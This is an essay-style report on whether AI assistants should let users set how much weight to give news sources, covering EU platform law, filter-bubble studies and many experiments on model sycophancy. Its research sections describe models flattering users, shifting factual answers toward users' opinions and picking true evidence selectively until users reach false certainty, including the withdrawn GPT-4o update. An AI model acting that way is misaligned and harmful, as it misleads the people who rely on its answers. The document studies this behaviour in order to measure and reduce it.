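EU law gives people some control over how online services select content, but no clear right to set an assistant's source weights. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and "any options" for users to modify them, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Platforms must therefore disclose any such options they offer, but Article 27 doesn't require them to offer any.

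The law firm Freshfields notes that this disclosure duty doesn't apply to search engines. The duty probably doesn't cover ChatGPT's search function, because the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT had been designated a Very Large Online Search Engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties that come with the designation.

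Article 38 does cover very large search engines. As Freshfields explains, they must offer a version of their recommender systems that doesn't use profiling. If regulators decide that an assistant's choice of sources counts as a recommender system, people could refuse sources picked based on their personal history, but they still couldn't demand that ChatGPT favour RÚV or ignore Útvarp Saga.

Vermeulen and Lemoine add that it is still unclear how far the designation extends beyond search to ChatGPT's ordinary chat function. OpenAI will also have to assess risks to media pluralism, and the two argue that this assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. The assessment could lead to better defaults without giving users a new setting.

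The European Media Freedom Act comes closer to a right to choose. From 8 May 2027, Article 20 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) will let users easily change the default settings of any device or interface that controls access to "media services providing programmes". This wording suits a television whose maker decides which channels appear first. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that summarises written news. It might cover a voice assistant that chooses a radio station, but the listener would gain a right to change the station, not the assistant's conclusions about the news.

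## Is following a user's source weights a form of sycophancy?

If users could set evidential weights, they could make an assistant agree with them without telling it what they believe. In the earlier example, outlet A's and outlet B's reports of a written EU offer almost exactly offset outlet C's denial. Without any new evidence, a voter who wants a yes can raise the probability to 0.90 by telling the assistant to ignore C, and a voter who wants a no can lower it to 0.10 by telling it to ignore A and B.

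### The objection and the reply

The objection is that users who can tell an assistant which sources to believe can get it to endorse any conclusion that at least one source supports. A voter who reads an opinion on Útvarp Saga's website knows whose it is, but the same opinion from an assistant looks like the judgment of a neutral system that has read everything.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as a model's support for a claim shifting toward the user's apparent stance, beyond any effect of new evidence the user has supplied. A source weight alone is not evidence about the claim, so an assistant that changes its stated view because of one seems to fit the definition.

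Following a user's method is different from flattering her beliefs. A historian might ask what one bishop's letters reveal about a famine, leaving aside every other record. An assistant that answers from the letters isn't flattering her, even if the bishop miscounted the dead. Her question has a correct answer, and she may not like it, because the letters could show that a bishop she admires hoarded grain.

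Botas and colleagues make a similar distinction about instructions. They don't consider it sycophantic to write one-sided talking points for someone who has to defend school uniforms in a debate. But if a doctor says a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge, a model that thinks the doctor is mistaken should say so, because the doctor needs that assessment to be correct.

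The reply works for the historian because she didn't choose the letters to support a conclusion. It wouldn't work for someone who settled on a conclusion first and then picked sources they knew would support it.

### Telling a method from flattery

Whether following a user's weight is sycophantic depends on whether the user's reason for it would be equally good if the source had said the opposite. An invented quotation is a reason to trust a newspaper less whatever it reports, whereas "they're wrong about Europe" is only an objection to its view. Timing is a clue, because someone who marked down a newspaper last year wasn't reacting to this morning's answer. But most people who know Útvarp Saga can guess its view of the EU, so a voter can set its weight in advance to get the answer they want. And a user who marks down an outlet after reading an answer may have just learned that its story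 was a hoax.

A genuine method for weighting sources applies even when the user dislikes the answer. A user can reasonably limit a weight to one subject, but someone who accepts official statistics when unemployment falls and rejects them when it rises isn't following a method. An assistant could help by showing the user a few other answers that a new setting would change.

Finally, the answer can either mention the settings or present the result as fact. An assistant that says "Going by Útvarp Saga, as you asked" is reporting what the user's settings produced, whereas one that says only "the trawlers will come on the first day" is endorsing the claim. The assistant controls this wording, whatever the user's motives. Even if users fool themselves with their settings, the assistant isn't being sycophantic when it honestly reports what those settings imply.

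Suppose a woman reads about bias in drug research and decides to half trust any trial paid for by the product's maker. Months later her doctor prescribes a new drug, and she asks whether it prevents strokes. Two company-funded trials found that it does, and a public one found that it doesn't. If each trial has a 0.8 chance of being right and the prior is 0.5, the probability that the drug works is 0.80 by default. Half trusting the company trials means treating them as coin tosses half of the time, which lowers their chance of being right to 0.65 and the probability that the drug works to about 0.46.

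She set the rule before she had a stake in the answer, so the rule looks like a method. It should also apply to the herbal remedy she likes, because its maker paid for its only trial, and applying it should lower the probability that the remedy works from 0.80 to 0.65. If she exempts the remedy, she is protecting a belief. In either case, the assistant should tell her that its default weights favour the drug by four to one, because she might stop taking the drug.

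The political case looks worse. A voter reads that access for trawlers depends on the negotiations, raises Útvarp Saga's weight for that subject only, and regenerates the answer. Yet a journalist who wants to know what the station's listeners have been told might choose the same settings. The assistant can't tell the two apart, but it doesn't need to, because "According to Útvarp Saga, trawlers would get access from the first day; the other sources say it depends on the negotiations" is an honest answer to both.

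Researchers could also test whether a model is applying the user's source weights or flattering the user. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes asking models the same question with and without a mistaken belief attached, such as "I think the answer is X". Researchers could similarly keep the source weights fixed and add or remove the user's opinion. If adding the opinion moved the answer towards it, the model would be flattering the user, because the weights hadn't changed.

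### How far current models defer to users

Sycophancy is older than today's assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found larger models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that Sharma and colleagues then studied five assistants for answers that matched users' views or copied their errors. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues traced such behaviour to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. The paper also describes another early experiment, in which just asking ten models "are you sure?" changed their answers 46% of the time on average.

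The best-known case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it.

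Models now differ widely in how much their answers shift with the user's attitude. Botas and colleagues tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, using more than 11,000 prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced. Other language models judged how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim. The resulting score compares the shift in a model's answers with the shift in the user's attitude, both measured in log odds. A score of 0 means the user's attitude has no effect, and 100 means the answer shifts as far as the user's attitude does. The table shows some of the scores from August 2026.

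| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

When a user seems to put the odds of a claim ten times higher, GLM-5.2's answer puts them nearly twice as high in conversation and about five times as high when the user sets a task. All 18 models deferred more to the user on tasks than in conversation, even though the researchers counted only tasks where the user needed the truth. This is a bad sign for evidential weights, because a weight is a standing instruction and so is closer to a task than to conversation. But the prompts contained doubtful claims, not source settings, and the size of the scores depends partly on which models judge the answers.

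A low score isn't always good, since a model that never changes its answer would also get one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compared how often models adopted a suggested answer from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy source's, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was less likely than Sonnet 5 to adopt wrong suggestions, but also less likely to adopt correct ones.

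Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to accept corrections from good sources. Switching off 1,000 internal parameters that supported sycophancy in two small models made them defer less to users, but they also made less use of reliable sources, even when those sources were right. Training an assistant to resist its users' opinions could therefore also make it less responsive to sources that users have good reason to trust.

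The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that models give in to gain approval. The user's mistaken belief shifted the models' answers about as much even when the models were told that only a private grader would see the result. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Vykopal and colleagues likewise found that posing as a believer barely changed which sources assistants cited.

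### What agreeable answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and were keener to use them again.

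In another of the experiments, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. That supports the worry about borrowed authority, because an answer shaped by a user's weights may look objective if it doesn't mention the weights. However, the participants were judging quarrels, and people may respond differently to an answer about fishing rights.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a study of 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they talked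 to the chatbot than when they decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

A version told to boost participants' confidence in their leanings brought them less close together than the ordinary version did, and the result was no longer clearly different from having no chatbot. The two studies are therefore compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared more and less sycophantic chatbots, while the reassuring result comes from comparing a chatbot with none. The findings conflict more on what users want, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful. However, that version was much more sycophantic than the products on the market. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found about as much sycophancy on average as in their ordinary chatbot,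 with no rise over time.

The chatbot brought people closer together when it stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Source weights could remove that benefit. If a voter blocks every outlet that disagrees with them, even an assistant that doesn't flatter will have few opposing arguments to offer.

### Misleading people with true evidence

An assistant can mislead a user without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increases by two" and then saw 8-10-12 would feel that their guess was confirmed, even though that sequence fits both rules.

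Only 5.9% of people using an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found the puzzle's rule, and participants' confidence in their guesses rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot showed random even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people dropped out of the random version, and the puzzle had no personal stakes, but the gap is large. The researchers also prove that if a chatbot draws its examples from each user's own guess, a population of ideal reasoners keeps the same spread of beliefs, on average, even as each person grows more certain.

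Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a longer conversation. A user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. One round works like this:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot looks at two true news items. Each is reassuring with probability 0.6 if vaccines are safe and 0.4 if they are dangerous.
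3. An impartial chatbot mentions one item at random. A sycophantic one mentions the item that better supports what she just said.
4. She updates her belief as if the choice had been random.

When a user voices doubt about vaccines, an impartial chatbot mentions a worrying item 40% of the time. A sycophantic one mentions a worrying item whenever at least one of the two items is worrying, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Each worrying item multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, so she becomes more likely to voice doubt in the next round. Once she has heard twelve more worrying items than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure of the false claim that vaccines are dangerous.

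The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. False certainty was less common when the chatbot was limited to true items than when it could also invent items. But the risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot, even if the chatbot chose items to please the user in only 10% of rounds. Also warning the user that the chatbot might be selective reduced the risk further, but it was still significantly raised when the chatbot was selective in 20% of rounds or more.

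That user knew the chatbot might be selective, but not how often it was. If she had known the exact rate, she could have corrected for it. Her odds for the false answer would have stayed at 1 to 1 on average, so they could have reached 99 to 1 in at most about 1% of conversations. This matters for source weights because users know which sources they have favoured, but they would still need to know how those sources choose their stories, and few people could do the correction in their heads.

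### Could a visible weight reduce sycophancy?

Without explicit settings, a model has to guess what its user wants, and may guess badly. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the person behind a message. On questions about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. The researchers also showed people messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. When asked what the writer wanted from another person, people answered emotional support or validation 94% of the time. When they imagined sending the message to an AI, the figure was 58%.

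An explicit weight might therefore reduce sycophancy, because the assistant would have a stated request to follow instead of guessing what the user wants. If a voter has asked for treaty texts and official documents first, the assistant has less reason to infer from a gloomy question that they want a gloomy answer. OpenAI took a related approach in 2025, when *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour as part of the remedy.

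This is a conjecture that no published experiment appears to have tested. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal representation of what users wanted, the models' validation of users changed a good deal, but their factual sycophancy changed little. The researchers leave open how people would react to seeing and overriding a model's assumptions.

Visible weights could also make sycophancy worse. Someone who marks down every health agency has revealed a lot about their views on vaccines, and a sycophantic model could tailor its answers to those views even when no health agency is among the sources. To test the conjecture, researchers could measure how much users' opinions change a model's answers with and without source settings. If the conjecture is right, opinions should have less effect when the weights are visible.

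### What the assistant may say in its own voice

A user's weights raise a question of honesty, separate from sycophancy, when they lead to a claim that the assistant judges false. The assistant can report the claim and what would follow from it, but it shouldn't adopt the claim as its own conclusion, because the user's settings don't change the facts. This is compatible with the developers' published rules on objectivity and honesty.

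Attribution isn't always enough, because a true report can mislead by leaving things out. Botas and colleagues want models to be "proactively honest", which means doing the task while pointing out assumptions that may be false. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a figure that the research supported. An assistant following source weights shouldn't replace the figure, because the historian wants to know what the bishop wrote. It should give her the bishop's figure and add its own estimate if the two differ much.

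Where that addition appears also matters. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Oleg Urminsky describes experiments on slanted questions about topics such as the health effects of caffeine. ChatGPT tended to spend several paragraphs on the side the question implied and mention the other side at the end, and this caveat was not enough to correct people's beliefs. A closing note such as "based on your settings" might do no better. If the default weights would lead to a different conclusion, the assistant should state that conclusion near the top, with enough evidence to explain the difference.

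Repeating this reminder in every answer would be tiresome, and the historian doesn't need it with her fortieth question about the letters. But the assistant should include it every time it gives a drug dose. It should also include it in anything written for other people, because a colleague who receives a summary doesn't know which sources its author told the assistant to trust.

Users can also give the assistant evidence that changes what it may honestly assert. When the harbour master sets her local news site to 0.9, the assistant learns only what she wants it to assume. If she also describes the stories she checked, it has a reason to trust the site more and can revise its own conclusion. The assistant can't confirm her count, so it should rely on that count less than on a record anyone can check.

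## Do people who choose their own sources end up worse informed?

Users who exclude most of the relevant evidence can end up badly informed even if the assistant describes its sources honestly. The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term *filter bubble* in 2011 for the way personalised search results and news feeds can narrow what a person sees. Users who set their own source weights could create such a bubble themselves.

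Choosing their own sources would make people worse informed only if they chose sources that agreed with them, those choices removed much of what they would otherwise have seen, and the loss made their beliefs less accurate. There is good evidence that many people prefer sources that agree with them. The evidence that this makes their beliefs less accurate is much weaker, partly because most experiments measure whether opinions change, not whether they are true.

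### What people choose

People pick more partisan news than Google shows them. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded the Google results that appeared on volunteers' screens around the American elections of 2018 and 2020, the links they clicked and the other websites they visited. They collected results from about 275 people in 2018 and more than 400 in 2020. Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap in scores between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican.

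| What the researchers measured | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News in the results people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed both groups much the same news, and their search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained the small gap between them. The gap was wider in the results people chose to click, and widest across everything they read. Even that gap, 0.134, was modest, about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart, a website further to the right. A source setting would let users apply their preferences before the results appeared, so their browsing is probably a better guide to how they would use it than their search results are.

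An experiment with a news app gives some idea of what people do with explicit controls. For *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built TailorMadeTimes, which used a language model to rewrite Associated Press articles according to each reader's slider settings. Of the 3,478 Americans who downloaded it, some got the sliders, and the rest got one fixed version of every article without knowing that other versions existed. For ten days, the researchers paid participants a dollar for each day they read at least three articles, but nothing for using the sliders.

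Some readers could choose a liberal or conservative version of the news, while others instead had a "Facts Only" option that removed opinion. Both groups could also make articles more entertaining, simpler, more positive or more negative. The table shows how they divided their reading time.

| Version | Readers with political options | Readers with "Facts Only" |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (the default) | 37% | 18% |
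| Liberal | 17% | Not available |
| Conservative | 8% | Not available |
| Facts Only | Not available | 46% |
| All the others together | 38% | 36% |

Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version and Republicans 25% on the conservative one, and hardly anyone used the sliders to see the other side's version. But Facts Only was far more popular than either, and about equally popular in both parties. People's choices evidently depend on which options they are given. No reader could choose between the political versions and Facts Only, so the study can't show how many would still pick a slanted version if a factual one were also available.

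People who want facts may still not choose the best outlets. In TailorMadeTimes, every version came from the same news agency, so a reader who wanted facts only had to press the button. Someone choosing between outlets has to judge which ones are factual, and Chopra and colleagues cite earlier research in which Americans were more likely to regard a political statement as factual if it suited their side. A voter could therefore raise Útvarp Saga's weight while sincerely trying to get more facts.

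People may also favour a source because it cheers them up. In the experiments in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, participants preferred sources biased towards good news and became more confident, although they probably didn't consider those sources more credible. This motive could be strong in patients choosing medical sources.

Readers experimented with the sliders at first, but most soon settled on one version and left it alone. Someone who sets source weights may likewise keep them long after forgetting why they chose them.

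### How much the choice narrows what they see

Few people see only sources that agree with them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed what active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About one in five users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Most of what the median user saw had nothing to do with public affairs, as political posts and news each made up only about 7% of it.

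But averages can hide a badly informed minority. Among Robertson and colleagues' volunteers, unreliable sites got about 3% of visits to news sites in 2018 and 2% in 2020, but 12% of the volunteers made 90% of the visits to unreliable sites. This group tended to be older and to identify as strong Republicans. If users weight sources in a similar pattern, most would do themselves little harm, but a few could cut themselves off from almost every reliable outlet.

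A source setting can also exclude more than a Facebook feed does. A Facebook user with mostly conservative friends still sees an occasional post from a liberal cousin, but a block list removes an outlet from every answer until the user changes the list. So these studies can't show how narrow a person's sources would become after a year with a strict block list.

People can also narrow their results by how they word a search, without choosing any sources. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, people gave their views on caffeine, nuclear energy and four other topics, then wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A rater judged that 9% to 34% of the terms, depending on the topic, leaned one way (for example, "caffeine health risks"). The direction of the lean correlated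 only weakly with the person's existing view, at 0.13 to 0.24.

The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had written their search to confirm what they already believed, so most of the slant seems unintentional.

A source weight might not correct a slanted search. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review's podcast that a search for the benefits of caffeine and a search for its risks sometimes returned different pages from the same website. Raising or lowering that website's weight would affect both pages equally.

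### Whether it changes what they believe

The largest experiment on this question found no detectable effect on political beliefs. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, Facebook ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 consenting users. These sources fell from 54% to 36% of what those users saw. Nyhan and colleagues compared them with the other users on eight measures, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims, and found no detectable difference. They could rule out all but small effects, of 0.12 standard deviations or less. Facebook's owner, Meta, took part in the research but had no power to block the results.

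TailorMadeTimes readers with sliders were more satisfied with the news, especially if they had Facts Only, but they scored about the same as readers without sliders on political polarisation and on a 15-question news quiz. The app changed how articles presented events but kept the main facts, so the quiz result doesn't show what happens when a reader's choice removes facts. Chopra and colleagues also pooled other experiments that changed how much news people got or how partisan it was, and found that the average effects on polarisation and knowledge were close to zero.

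These results are strong evidence against the idea that filter bubbles are a main cause of political polarisation, but they have limits. The Facebook experiment removed agreeable sources, while a user who sets weights would often be adding them, and Nyhan and colleagues warn that adding them could have a larger effect. The experiment also lasted only three months, and many participants had already spent years on Facebook. Most participants also had firm political views and other sources of news, such as television.

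People change their beliefs more easily on topics they know less about. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 346 undergraduates in the Netherlands to search Google for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. The caffeinated version was chosen by 52% of those who searched for benefits and 36% of those who searched for risks. People often ask assistants about topics like this, such as a supplement or a new drug, and the answer may be all they read on the subject. A slanted set of sources could do more harm on these topics than in politics.

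That experiment assigned people their search terms, but most people write fairly neutral terms when they choose their own. In another study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after a search. Two people who started one point apart on the scale were still 0.64 points apart, on average, after using their own terms, and 0.55 points apart when the researchers made everyone use the balanced term "caffeine health benefits and risks". Slanted searching therefore explained only a small part of why people kept their earlier beliefs.

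Searching can even correct people who are looking for confirmation. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* describes an experiment in which searching online reduced belief in a piece of misinformation about Koreans, whatever goal the researchers gave participants. Belief fell most among participants who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to search with a particular conclusion in mind. But searching also worsened participants' feelings towards South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, the ethnic Koreans who live in Japan.

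Skill may matter too. In the health study *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, researchers gave some participants a negative bias before they searched. Those with low scores for online health literacy looked at fewer pages that contradicted their beliefs, while those with high scores looked at more. Neither group's beliefs changed much.

### How rational people can stay apart

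Two people can weight sources differently and reach different conclusions without either reasoning badly. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 70% chance that EU membership would lower food prices in Iceland. She finds an unfamiliar outlet that is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time).

A good outlet would agree with her 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and a useless one 50% of the time. If the outlet reports that prices would fall, the chance that it is good rises from 0.50 to 0.66/(0.66 + 0.50), or about 0.57. If it reports that they wouldn't fall, the chance drops to 0.34/(0.34 + 0.50), or about 0.40. A neighbour who thinks the claim only 30% likely should adjust the outlet's weight in the opposite direction after reading the same article.

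The voter can reasonably use her new weight when the outlet reports on something else, but applying it to the same claim would be a mistake, because her prior would count both as a reason to believe the claim and as a reason to doubt the outlet. Before she read anything, the outlet had a 0.7 chance of being right on average, so by Bayes' rule its report that prices wouldn't fall should lower her probability that they would from 0.70 to 0.50. If she marks the outlet down for disagreeing with her and then uses the lower weight to judge that same report, her probability falls only to 0.54.

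The error grows with the number of reports. If ten such outlets report independently and split five against five, the voter's probability should stay at 0.70. If she first adjusts every outlet's weight according to whether it agreed with her, it rises to 0.92. Her neighbour, making the same mistake, would go from 0.30 to 0.08, so balanced evidence would have driven them further apart. An assistant makes this mistake easy if it lets people read an answer, mark down the outlets they disagreed with and generate the answer again.

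Even people who avoid the mistake may never agree. In 2016, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz published a proof that two people who follow Bayes' rule can go on disagreeing after both see the same unlimited series of reports. This can happen if they are uncertain how reliable the reports are and start with different views of that reliability. If they know how reliable the reports are, they will eventually agree about the truth.

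For example, a radio station might report repeatedly on the same yes-or-no claim, using fresh evidence each time, and answer yes 60% of the time. The claim could be true and the station right 60% of the time, or the claim could be false and the station right only 40% of the time. More reports would make the 60% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't help anyone tell which explanation is correct.

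Suppose that, before hearing any reports, one listener thinks the station is nine times as likely to be 60% accurate as 40% accurate, while another thinks 40% is twice as likely as 60%. If both start out undecided about the claim, the first will end up 90% sure that it is true and the second 33% sure, and they will stay there. They would end up agreeing if both were certain that the station was right more often than not. But the economists showed that, under some assumptions, even very slight doubt about reliability can leave a large disagreement.

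More coverage of the disputed question therefore won't always lead two users to agree. If the station is about equally accurate across subjects, it would help more to check its reports on other questions where both users accept the same answer.

### One answer or a list of links

Most of the evidence on filter bubbles comes from feeds and lists of links, where readers can see the headlines they skip. An assistant's single answer could leave users better informed by including opposing evidence they would not have clicked on, but it can also hide what their settings have excluded.

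Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a political question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Some used a search engine that returned links, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without references. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of documents.

People who used the search engine wrote almost as many queries against their own view as in favour of it, with a gap of only 1% of all their queries. With the chatbots, the gap was 15–16%, and references did not change it. The researchers suggest that people express more opinion when they write in full sentences to something that replies conversationally. For example, one participant began a question about student debt by calling American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy".

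The more slanted questions had little effect on what people concluded. Participants' stated attitudes and essays were much the same in all three groups, perhaps because the chatbots' answers were balanced. But when the researchers showed everyone two new articles, the chatbot users favoured the one they agreed with by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the others. Such a large difference is hard to interpret, because each group had only about 40 people and attitudes were so similar across the groups.

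A second experiment came closer to testing an evidential weight. Researchers gave some chatbots only documents that took one side or were neutral, and instructed them to slant their answers toward that side. When the slant matched the participant's view, the surplus of agreeable queries rose to 43%. Participants' attitudes also moved 0.27 points on a six-point scale further in the direction they already leaned, while attitudes did not move with the neutral chatbot. That difference fell just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. A chatbot slanted against participants' views made their essays more balanced but hardly changed what they asked.

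The participants clearly noticed when a chatbot was biased against them. They rated a chatbot that agreed with them as only slightly more favourable to their side than a neutral one, and that difference could have been due to chance. Users who had forgotten their own settings might likewise miss a slant in their favour.

A single AI answer doesn't always mislead people more than a list of search results does. Leung and Urminsky gave 774 people ChatGPT's answers to some of the slanted queries they had tested on Google. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far apart people's beliefs were after reading responses to opposite queries.

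| Topic | Google results | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

The chatbot divided people more on crime, less on nuclear energy and about equally on gas prices. These were separate experiments with an early version of ChatGPT, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the content of an answer matters more than whether it comes as a paragraph or a list. Conlon and Schwardmann more recently found that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which also fits this reading.

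A developer can broaden an answer without annoying users. In another of Leung and Urminsky's studies, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Half received an answer designed to be as relevant as possible, and half received one that covered several perspectives. Those who received the broader answer came away with a more favourable view of older people's mental ability, and they rated the answer just as useful and relevant as the other group rated theirs.

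Asking users to correct for their own slant worked less well. A second search did not weaken the link between people's earlier and later beliefs about caffeine. When the researchers asked people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search, the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks fell from 1.67 points to 0.87.

A broader answer isn't necessarily more accurate. The study on ageing measured whether opinions shifted, and a more favourable opinion of older people's mental abilities could be less accurate. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broadening a search can expose some people to misinformation they would not otherwise have seen. When the evidence has settled a question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, giving both sides equal space would mislead people.

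Rewriting the user's question is a less intrusive remedy. An early AI version of Microsoft's Bing sometimes turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. Urminsky said on the podcast that slanted queries no longer pushed people's beliefs apart on the topics where it did this. An assistant could do the same while still using only the sources its user chose. If a voter limited it to Útvarp Saga and asked why EU membership would ruin the fisheries, the voter would also see anything the station had published on the other side.

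## What limits could make user-set weights safer?

Researchers have built a few tools that let people change how much weight a system gives its sources. Tests of these tools were small and rarely measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate, but they give some idea of which limits would help.

### Sliders on a fact-checking tool

In *Believe it or not*, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018) tested a tool that finds articles about a claim. It estimates each source's reputation and whether each article supports the claim, then combines these estimates into a verdict. Users can correct either estimate with a slider and watch the verdict change, so the reputation slider sets an evidential weight.

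The researchers ran three experiments in which paid online workers judged the same five claims. In the first, 113 people used a version of the tool without sliders. About half saw only headlines and sources, and the rest also saw the tool's estimates. One claim falsely stated that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension for failing a drug test. The tool misclassified 80% of the articles about this claim, apparently because it had learned from unrelated stories that a headline naming Woods supports the claim.

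People who saw the tool's mistakes tended to repeat them. A wrong estimate worsened their judgments more than a correct one improved them, and the benefit of correct estimates fell just short of statistical significance. Wrong estimates still did harm after everyone had seen the tool's overall verdict.

In the second experiment, 109 people could win or lose up to 20 points on each claim, depending on their confidence. The 58 who had sliders scored about 1.7 points more per claim than the others, but this difference could easily be chance. They did better on average on the three claims where the tool was less accurate. On the two it got right, typical scores were about the same in both groups, but the weaker scorers with sliders did worse than the weaker scorers without them.

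The share of people who used the sliders fell from 79% on the first claim to about 45% on the last three. People who moved the sliders scored no better than people in the same group who didn't. The researchers suggest that trying the sliders on the first claim may have taught people to question the tool. If so, people benefited more from seeing how the verdict depended on its inputs than from choosing better inputs.

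The third experiment, with 106 people, found no sign that the points system affected accuracy or effort. None of the three experiments can isolate the effect of source weights, because people could also correct the tool's reading of an article, and a misreading caused its error about Woods. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that biased users could override correct verdicts and build their own echo chambers.

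In a later study of a similar tool, *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), 40 people checked claims about COVID-19 with and without sliders. With sliders, they spent more time reading the underlying articles and did not report more mental effort. The researchers also asked how correct participants thought each claim was, but did not analyse those answers.

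### Trusted friends and a personalised AI

Some people would rather choose whose judgment to rely on than rate outlets themselves. In *Leveraging Structured Trusted-Peer Assessments to Combat Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and Karger (2022) asked social media users about a filter that would remove misinformation. Of the 154 who answered, 54% saw value in it, but 48% had doubts or objected, mostly because they assumed the platform would run it.

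The researchers then built Trustnet, a small social network where users could mark articles as accurate or inaccurate, say whose assessments they trusted, and filter their feeds by those assessments. Fourteen people used it for a week. One saw only articles that trusted sources had confirmed, while others looked for articles that someone had disputed. Nobody marked an article as inaccurate if it came from a news outlet they had labelled trustworthy, though some asked questions about such articles. The outlets may have deserved that trust, but people may also check outlets less carefully once they trust them.

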